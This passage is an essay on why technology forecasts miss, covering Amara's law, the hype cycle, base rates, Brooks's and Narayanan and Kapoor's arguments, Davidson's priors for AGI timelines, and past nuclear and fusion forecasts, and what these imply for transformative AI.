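# Overestimating the speed and impact of transformative technologies, and what the record implies for AI

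## Amara's law, the hype cycle and base rates

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will work, when people will adopt it and how much difference it will make. Engineers, investors, governments and journalists have all published such forecasts, and many of their dates turned out wrong. The usual examples are fusion power and flying cars, which failed to arrive on time, and solar power, which grew faster than forecast. People now cite this record in a dispute over when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some argue that because forecasters promised fusion too soon for decades, people who expect transformative AI soon are probably making the same mistake.

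That inference holds only if the errors run mostly in one direction and the old technologies resemble the new one. Two popular generalisations, a saying called Amara's law and a curve called the hype cycle, seem to settle the direction of the errors.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara worked at the Stanford Research Institute and then headed the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. Amara's law is that people "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but expect too little of it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates the sentence to 1978 but cites no document. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Matt Ridley reports what he was told by Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade from 1984. Saffo expected the first instance to be buried in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. He also said that Amara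 considered it an observation rather than a law, and that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s.

A similar saying has a firmer date. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. He called it "a modern maxim", so he evidently did not coin it. Bill Gates changed the intervals to two and ten years in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, according to WIST (2023), an online collection of quotations. Licklider's saying is about what people can do, whereas Amara's is about the effect of a technology. The difference matters because a machine can work by the predicted date and still have little effect for decades.

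Amara's sentence makes two claims that need separate explanations. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column written for the magazine *IEEE Micro*, attributes the short-run error to friction. A product that works in the laboratory still has to overcome obstacles such as procurement, compatibility, training and users' habits, which designers rarely foresee. In the column's example of digital music, MP3 compression solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no workable licences or payment models. The industry took roughly another two decades to reorganise around streaming.

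On the same account, people underestimate a technology's long-run impact because its effects accumulate. Once people overcome the frictions, thousands of firms experiment in parallel and copy what works, and the results combine in ways no single participant could have foreseen. The internet is the standard example. In 1998, three years after the first great excitement about it, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. Ridley quotes the remark as typical of the scepticism that follows early disappointment.

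Both mechanisms are plausible, but examples chosen in hindsight do not test them, and the law is hard to test because it does not define the short run or the long run. Ridley estimates that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little in its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Licklider and Gates thought people already expected too little over ten years. A forecast of transformative AI within ten years is therefore probably too optimistic if Ridley is right, and probably too cautious if they are. A technology that disappoints and never recovers does not fit the law, because it has no long-run impact to underestimate, but an enthusiast can always reply that the short run is not over.

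### The hype cycle

Gartner, which sells research and advice to corporate buyers of technology, turned a similar idea into a chart called the hype cycle. Its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in a 1995 report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". The system administrator and blogger David Gerard traces the graph to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had observed that publicity for an innovation peaks well before the innovation is useful to a company's IT department. Fenn's curve includes a recovery after the peak, whereas Fosdick did not assume that usefulness would follow.

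The chart plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, start the cycle with a "technology trigger", which is a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release that attracts attention while only laboratory prototypes exist. Media coverage then drives visibility up to the "peak of inflated expectations". The first products sold at this stage are expensive and awkward, and most need a lot of customisation. Bluetooth headsets sold for $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to cost about $5 eventually. Start-ups enter the market to take advantage of the publicity, and a few aggressive companies run pilots.

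Then the early products fail in public. Press coverage turns hostile, vendors merge or close, and the technology enters the "trough of disillusionment" with less than 5 percent of its intended users having adopted it. Work on the technology continues, and a few early adopters find some benefit. On the "slope of enlightenment", the surviving vendors release second- and third-generation products, and companies learn where the technology is worth using. The cycle ends at the "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption rises quickly. Linden and Fenn put the start of the plateau at adoption by about 30 percent of the target audience.

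Linden and Fenn claim that most technologies follow this pattern because human attitudes stay the same whatever the technology. Their own list of exceptions weakens the claim considerably. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but find too few buyers, and others go extinct before they reach the plateau. Video on demand was listed as a ghost in 2003, but streaming has since made it an ordinary way to watch television. The timing also varies widely. Linden and Fenn allow five to eight years for a normal technology to complete the cycle, two to four for a fast one, and one or two decades for a slow one. Their colleague Mark Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype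 Cycle'*. The model allows so many routes and speeds that it is difficult to think of a history that would count against it.

Another problem is that the vertical axis combines two different quantities. By Linden and Fenn's own account, "vacuous hype" lifts the early part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption lift the later part. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, using media citations, stock market activity and enquiries from clients. Gerard endorses the objection that, past the bottom of the trough, the chart only tracks technologies already known to have succeeded. The chart remains popular despite these problems, and Gartner (2026) issued a new edition for AI on 1 October.

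### What became of the technologies on the charts

Gartner publishes new charts every year, so anyone can check the old ones. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for the sequence of peak, disappointment and recovery, and found results that were inconsistent with the firm's reports. They kept the idea of hype but suggested looking for its patterns within older models of the technology life cycle, with or without Gartner's curve.

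Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had worked at Netscape and VMware, looked for a retrospective the same year, found none and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had varied outcomes. Object-oriented programming became commonplace. "Emergent computing" dropped out of public awareness. Speech recognition looked nearly finished but took decades longer. Some entries hardly moved. Mullany observes, in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017), that quantum computing was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was when he wrote. Other technologies were late to appear on the charts. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, without ever having been placed at the peak.

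Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thought people believe in the cycle because they remember their past predictions as better than they were, and because they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are still all around them.

The clearest figures come from The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), which extended his work. Using Gartner's data, it estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If both estimates rest on the same set of technologies, the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that climb out of the trough. About half of all the technologies must therefore have entered the trough, with about three in ten of the total staying there, while the other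 half never entered it. The Economist gives cloud computing as an example of steady growth without euphoria or bust, and Web3 and home 3D printers as examples of a boom with no recovery so far.

These numbers are rough because Gartner's analysts chose which technologies to chart and judged where to put them. The management scholar Ethan Mollick told the magazine that such "vibe-based data" can settle very little. A technology counted as stuck may also just be slow, as speech recognition was. Still, two independent analyses of the charts, and an extension of one of those analyses, all go against the claim that most technologies follow the hype cycle. A fall into the trough is weak evidence either that a technology will recover or that it is finished. The counts also omit how many years separated a forecast from the event, which is what matters most for AI timelines.

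### Reference classes, signed errors and three kinds of date

Arguments from the record compare a new case with a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. The *base rate* is how often some outcome occurred in that class, and the forecaster uses it as a starting probability before considering what is special about the new case. The Economist's estimates show how much this probability depends on the choice of class. A forecaster might give a technology that has just fallen into the trough a one in five chance of completing the cycle, based on every technology on Gartner's charts, or two in five, based only on those that reached the trough. Both counts are correct, and the second class is better here only because it takes into account that the technology has already reached the trough.

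Lateness can be measured by a forecast's *signed error*, which is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. A forecast of 1990 for something that happened in 2005 has a signed error of +15, and a positive number means that the event came later than forecast. Two forecasts that miss by +15 and −15 years have an average signed error of zero, although neither was any good. An average near zero therefore shows only that the forecasts were not early or late on average. If the event has still not happened, the size of the error is unknown, but it has a minimum. A forecast of 2010 for something that still hasn't happened in 2026 has an error of at least +16, and a study that drops such cases will make forecasters look better than they were.

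Which event the forecaster had in mind also matters. A technology has a *capability date*, when it first works; a *deployment date*, when it is in wide ordinary use; and an *impact date*, when it measurably changes the economy or society. Electric power in industry took decades to reach all three. Ridley notes that light bulbs, dynamos, turbines and motors all worked well by 1885, which gives the capability date. Electric motors did not drive roughly half of the machinery in American factories until about 1920, a reasonable deployment date. The impact date falls in the 1920s, when American manufacturing productivity rose sharply as owners rebuilt their plants around the motors.

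Suppose that someone in 1880 had forecast electric industry for 1900. The forecast looks too cautious when scored against the capability date, with a signed error of −15 years, but too optimistic when scored against the deployment date, with an error of +20 years. Much of the disagreement over whether forecasters tend to be too cautious or too optimistic comes from people scoring against different dates. Amara's law concerns a third date, when the technology's effects appear.

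People who study or cite the record fall into three camps. Some think technologies usually arrive later than forecast, so any predicted date for transformative AI should be pushed back. Others think technologies arrive sooner than forecast, at least in fields like solar power, gene sequencing and recent AI, where progress has repeatedly exceeded experts' expectations. The rest find errors in both directions and no overall bias. If they are right, the record is a reason for wide uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, but not for moving the predicted date earlier or later.

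## The argument that AI will arrive late because earlier technologies did

People who expect AI to arrive late have more than a list of embarrassing forecasts. They also have an explanation of why technologies take so long, and they think it applies to AI. Put together from its main defenders, the argument runs as follows:

1. A technology changes the economy only after researchers have made it work, companies have turned it into products, and people and organisations have reorganised around those products.
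2. This has usually taken decades, and the later stages depend on habits, equipment, institutions and laws more than on how good the technology is.
3. AI has to go through the same stages, and greater capability will not let it skip the slow ones.
4. Forecasters tend to ignore the slow stages or assume that they will go smoothly, so their dates are too early.
5. Transformative AI is therefore unlikely soon, and anyone who expects it within about a decade should push the date back.

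The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made much of the case for long delays. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that AI will face similar delays, although they avoid giving dates.

### Rodney Brooks and his dated predictions

Brooks used to direct MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he listed seven common mistakes, two of which directly concern timing.

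One mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. In the MIT Technology Review version of *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks recalls showing sponsors how much music an iPod costing $400 or less could store. Capacity rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, and at that rate it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256. Once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, few people had a reason to pay for more. Brooks thought that people were extrapolating in the same way from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and he called its success "an isolated event". His view of deep learning has held up poorly, since by his own later account large language models are built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

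Brooks's point about deployment is stronger. Factories still run on programmable logic controllers, a type of industrial computer introduced in 1968, and one major manufacturer told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. Expensive equipment is only part of the reason why deployment is slow. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, by 1996, because the old one was going to run out of addresses. At the end of 2017, its share of traffic still ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on the category, although there was no technical obstacle to adopting it. Brooks admitted that, based on his own rules of thumb, he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010.

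In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks puts rough numbers on the delays. A research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software typically takes another twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. The technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over fifty years of continuous use at scale. Hype spreads much faster, and Brooks thinks people mistake its speed for the speed of everything else. His numbers come from long experience and a handful of examples, so they are not a measured base rate. When a reader asked whether the intervals were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples, which is a fair warning but doesn't establish whether the intervals are shrinking.

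On 1 January 2018 Brooks also published dated predictions of his own about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. For example, he had expected a laboratory robot to carry a parcel from a van into a house no earlier than 2025, and by January 2026 he had still seen nothing of the kind. He had also offended some readers by predicting that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. The electric share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, according to his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

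The scorecard is good evidence that the dates many enthusiasts gave in 2018 were too early, but much weaker evidence that Brooks can predict when a technology will arrive. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct whether the event comes a day after the date or never. Brooks also scores his own predictions, sometimes generously. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing even though they are a form of deep learning. His biggest surprise was how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew, from a total of 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026, or 38 percent a year. He had made no prediction about this, so it does not affect his score.

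### Invention, application and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" to mean that AI will affect society through the same slow process as other powerful general-purpose technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a method with new capabilities, such as a large language model. Innovation turns the method into an application, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion starts when individuals adopt the application, perhaps to make simple apps of their own, and continues as people and organisations adapt to what it makes possible.

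Different things limit the speed of each stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A change to the product removed that obstacle, but changes that require many organisations to act together are harder. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost.

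The standard historical example is again the slow electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David used it to explain why measured productivity in his own time was growing slowly even as computers spread. Electrification had also looked disappointing at first. In 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on David's work.

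The explanation in David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) begins with factory layout. In a steam-powered plant, a large central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which brought limited gains. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But an owner needed a new factory to get the full benefit, and had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) credits the new factories with both saving capital and raising labour productivity, and so with the marked acceleration in manufacturing productivity after the First World War.

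The analogy is weakest where AI could do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not design a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software, train the staff and redesign the procedures that its own adoption requires. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the system, so improving its design would not remove them. Their reply is convincing for air traffic control, where institutions have to agree on a change, but less so for a new company with no old procedures to replace.

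Separating capability from impact has some support from the other side of the debate. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this in a discussion with one of them. A single forecast proves little, but this one is a counterexample to the idea that AI capabilities always arrive late.

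Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on that idea. They expect slow impact even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. This makes their view hard to test with early evidence. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Both sides would expect a slow start, so they disagree mainly about whether diffusion will speed up once the systems are much more capable.

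### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The *planning fallacy* may explain why forecasters keep underestimating delays they know about. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in the late 1970s as the tendency to forecast a project from a near-best case while knowing that similar projects ran late. A planner who takes the *inside view* lists the remaining steps and estimates the time for each, which leaves out problems nobody has thought of yet. A planner who takes the *outside view* sets the details aside and asks how long similar projects took.

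Kahneman's own example was a team he belonged to that set out to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision-making. The members' estimates for finishing ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

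An AI company is taking the inside view if it expects to build human-level AI in five years because only a few research problems remain. The textbook team's experience is a good reason to doubt that date. But Kahneman's expert could recall a set of similar projects, most of which had finished. Nobody has finished a project to build human-level AI, so a forecaster has to decide which other projects resemble it. The planning fallacy also concerns people's plans for their own work, so it applies less to an outsider who extrapolates a measured trend and could err in either direction.

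### Turning a record of failure into a probability

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He works out how much the failure to develop it so far should count against success soon. An introductory post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and have since heard only how much research people were doing and that AGI did not yet exist.

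Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the model treats AI development as a sequence of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. In the simplest version, each calendar year is one trial, and every year has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. The forecaster starts with an estimate, *p*, for the first year. Every failure is a sign that the problem is hard, so after *n* failed years the estimate for the next one drops to 1 / (1/*p* + *n*). To get the chance that the next *m* years all fail, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure in each. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (1/*p* + *n* − 1) / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1). Subtracting that from one gives the chance of at least one success:

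*m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *p* = 1/300, Davidson's central value, and 70 failed years from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 10/379, about 2.6 percent. The table shows how much the answer depends on *p*. Its last column uses the 65 failed years up to 2021, when Davidson published, and the 15 years from then to 2036.

| First-year chance, *p* | AGI within 10 years of 2026 | AGI within 15 years of 2021 |
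|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| 1/2 | 12.3% | 18.5% |

With *p* at 1/300, the same formula would have given a ten-year chance of 3.2 percent in 1956, before anyone had failed, and seventy years without AGI lower that by only about half a percentage point. The result is low mainly because the starting estimate was low. With *p* at 1/2, the ten-year chance would have fallen much further over the same period, from 91 percent to 12 percent. After 70 failures, no value of *p* can produce a ten-year chance above 12.5 percent.

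So the choice of *p* matters a great deal, and the history of AI does not supply it. Davidson chose his value by looking at other ambitious technologies and research problems, so the forecaster still has to pick a reference class. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a precise figure, but the formula is still useful for showing what someone must have assumed to reach a given probability.

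These are also probabilities that AGI will be developed by a given date. If AI has to reach AGI before it can transform the economy, the chance of transformative AI within ten years must be lower still, because new technology takes time to spread. If less capable systems could transform the economy on their own, the calculation does not apply to them.

### Counting research effort instead of years

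Calendar years are a poor unit for a fast-growing field. The formula gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as a recent year, when many more did. If success depends on the amount of work, the next ten years could offer far more chances of success than any earlier decade.

If research effort doubles every ten years, each decade contains slightly more work than all the previous decades combined. If one trial is the work of an average year since 1956, there have been 70 trials so far and the next decade will add about 70 more. With *p* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI in that decade rises from 2.6 percent to about 16 percent. If one trial is instead the smaller amount of work done in 1956, there have been about 1,770 trials, the next decade will add about 1,780, and the chance is 46 percent. The two calculations assume the same past and future effort and differ only in the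 unit to which the 1/300 applies, so a forecaster who switches from years to effort has to reconsider *p*.

Davidson himself adjusts the model by using other kinds of trial, based on researcher-years and on the computing power used to develop AI. He also varies the field's starting date and the weight of the initial estimate, and allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. According to an abstract of his report, his central estimate is about an 8 percent chance that someone develops AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices give 1 to 18 percent. The central estimate is about twice the 4 percent that the calendar-year formula gives for the same period.

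Even the adjusted model uses only how much work has been done and the fact that nobody has succeeded. A program that could only play draughts and a system that falls just short of AGI both count as failures, and both lower the estimate. Davidson left out evidence of how close systems have come because he wanted to know what a forecaster should believe before looking at how well AI systems perform.

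## Nuclear power, fusion, flying cars and moon bases

The technologies that people most often cite as late fell short for different reasons. Engineers generated electricity from nuclear fission in 1951 and had an officially approved flying car by 1956, but buyers wanted far fewer reactors and flying cars than forecasters expected. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times, and then the American government decided not to pay for a base. Fusion is the most useful case for considering whether technical obstacles will delay AI, while the other three are more useful for considering cost, demand or politics.

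### What Lewis Strauss promised

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Opponents of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as an example of the industry's false promises. The industry's defenders reply that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei. All commercial reactors use fission, which splits heavy ones.

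In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, made the fullest case that Strauss was referring to fusion. He championed the AEC's fusion programme, Project Sherwood, but it was still secret, so he could not have named it in a speech. A biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son supported this reading. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, argues against it in *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's history of the phrase. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that Strauss meant fusion. Strauss's staff had proposed material on the civilian reactor programme, and the speech dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He replied that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion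 programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

Wellock's evidence is convincing, so the phrase counts as a failed forecast about fission, but it is a poor guide to what experts believed. Strauss said he was speaking for himself, and the power industry quickly disowned the prediction. The president of one Cleveland utility called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even with free uranium, a utility would have to pay for the plant, the wires and the staff. Strauss also gave no date, so we can't calculate a signed error for his forecast.

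### Nuclear capacity in 2000

Official forecasts of reactor capacity are better evidence because they include numbers and dates. In 1972 the AEC expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the US Energy Information Administration. A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* gives two forecasts from 1974, one by the AEC and one by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. At the end of 2000, the IAEA counted 351 GW in operation worldwide.

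| Forecast for 2000 | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC 1972, United States | 825–1,500 | about 98 | 8–15 |
| AEC 1974, United States | 850–1,400 | about 98 | 9–14 |
| AEC 1974, world | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7–11 |
| IAEA 1974, world | 3,600–5,300 | 351 | 10–15 |

The IAEA's lower figure was its "most likely" estimate and the higher one its maximum. The agency had allowed for slower growth. World capacity grew by about 29 percent a year between 1965 and 1975, and reaching 3,600 GW by 2000 required only about 16 percent a year. Actual growth was between 5 and 6 percent. Goodman and Krymm also knew about most of the obstacles, including financing, licensing and public opposition, and remarked that nuclear forecasts had become "a function of the optimism of the forecaster". Their reference case was still ten times too high, as the planning fallacy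 would predict.

Earlier forecasts had been more modest. In 1962, American forecasters expected the country to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. Orders for reactors then rose rapidly, and by 1971 forecasters expected 151 GW. The actual figure was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was somewhat too low and the 1971 forecast was almost three times too high.

Forecasters then spent years revising their numbers downwards. In 1975, the US government cut its low forecast for the country's nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 to 625 GW, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded. A later IAEA table gave a world total of 1,030 to 1,650 GW for 2000, still three to five times too high. A chart in IAEA (1989) shows that the agency's low projections kept falling through the 1980s.

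### Demand, construction costs and regulation

Slower growth in electricity demand explains a large part of the error. Before the oil crisis of 1973, forecasters expected electricity consumption in rich countries to keep growing by 7 to 8 percent a year. At 7.5 percent, American consumption would have grown sevenfold between 1973 and 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett report that growth fell to 2.9 percent a year between 1974 and 1993. At that rate, consumption would only have doubled by 2000. On these figures, a forecaster who was right about everything except demand would have overestimated nuclear capacity by a factor of about three.

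Other forecasters made the same mistake about demand. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compared several models from the early 1970s and found that all of them had greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000. Utilities reacted quickly once growth slowed, and by the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled plans for nine more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The industry's collapse began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which people often blame for it. The last American order of that era came in 1978, and by 1994 utilities had completed no reactor ordered after 1973.

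Demand cannot be the whole explanation, because the AEC's lowest American forecast was more than eight times too high. Nuclear power also took a much smaller share of the market than forecasters expected, and construction costs are the most obvious reason. Gielecki and Hewlett give averages for 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. Utilities expected plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to cost $298 per kilowatt, but they cost $623. For plants begun ten years later, the estimate was $794 and the actual cost was $2,132. Utilities raised their estimates over that decade, but costs rose faster. Even when a plant was 90 percent complete, its owners underestimated the final cost by about 14 percent on average.

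Engineers generally expect costs to fall as they build more of the same thing. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that the cost of American nuclear plants more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity built. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs examined, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987, although the modelled reactor stayed the same.

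People disagree about how much regulators were to blame for the rising costs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the 72 percent figure to argue that tighter rules made plants expensive to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured a smaller direct effect. They modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, and attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety procedures and inspectors interrupting the work. Another 30 percent or so came from redesign, partly for safety. Much of the rest came from worsening productivity that no regulation had directly required. In one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools, materials or space, or had to wait for other crews. Regulation was therefore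 a major cause of the rising costs, but poor site management also contributed.

Other countries' experience is evidence that costs did not have to rise. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s and at least doubled in France, while in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since. It attributes China's record to domestic suppliers, steady regulation and cheap state finance. South Korea cut its costs by about 40 percent between its first reactor and its most recent, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Outsiders have verified few of the Asian figures, but the differences between countries are too large to dismiss.

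World nuclear capacity had reached only 377 GW by the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. That is 7 percent more than in 2000. Official forecasts are nonetheless rising again. The 2026 edition of the IAEA's projections raised the low estimate for 2050 by 14 percent in a single year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*.

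### Fusion and the forecasts of the 1950s

The best-known fusion forecast came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the UN's first conference on peaceful atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". The wording could describe a laboratory experiment, but Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported it as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. At the second conference, in 1958, he kept to his date for generating electricity from fusion. Nobody has yet generated electricity from fusion commercially, so the forecast was at least 51 years too early.

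Bhabha was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that nearly all the scientists in Geneva thought practical fusion power was many years off. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, guessed that it would not come before the end of the 20th century. Some experts agreed with Bhabha. *When fusion was almost there* (Arnoux, 2014) reported that Amasa Bishop, who ran the American programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two".

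General Electric began fusion research in 1956, and at the 1964 New York World's Fair it showed visitors a fusion experiment that went off with a flash and a bang every few minutes. Many left believing that fusion electricity would arrive soon. A year later the company reviewed its research and concluded that an economically successful fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

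Physics was the main obstacle in these decades. Fusion fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms come apart, and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than the machine puts in. Early machines lost heat much faster than their designers had expected. The tokamak, a doughnut-shaped Soviet design that holds the plasma in place with magnets, improved performance dramatically from the late 1960s, when Bhabha's twenty years were already more than half over.

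### Whether fusion was late for lack of money

Fusion researchers often say that their later forecasts depended on funding they never received. Their best evidence is the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which estimated when a demonstration reactor would be built at several levels of funding. The estimate was about 1990 for the most expensive path and 1998 for the reference path, and the planners gave no date for the lowest level of spending. In the same year, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL fusion power demonstration study* outlined a plan to show before the end of the century that fusion was commercially feasible.

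The government then spent far less than the plan required. The estimated cost of the programme, from its start to a working demonstration reactor, was about $36 billion in 1990 dollars, and the United States had spent about $11 billion by 1990. By then, planners had postponed the reactor to 2020. The Department of Energy (1985) explained that the goal of a working reactor by 2000 dated from the energy crisis, and that economic conditions and priorities had since changed. Congress cut the programme's budget by another 40 percent in fiscal year 1996 and told it to emphasise science more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

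It is therefore unfair to count the 1998 date as an ordinary failed prediction. But two machines that did get built give reason to doubt that the money would have been enough. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton started up in 1982, and its builders hoped to get as much power out of the fusion reactions as they used to heat the plasma. In 1994 it reached about 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, little more than a quarter of the heating power.

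The other machine is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, which is not designed to generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to produce the first plasma in 2016, but they later moved the date to 2019 and then to 2025. Under a schedule announced in 2024, research would start in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel most suitable for a power plant, would start in 2039. Despite many billions of dollars in funding, the project has been delayed by defective components, the pandemic and the difficulty of assembling parts made in many countries.

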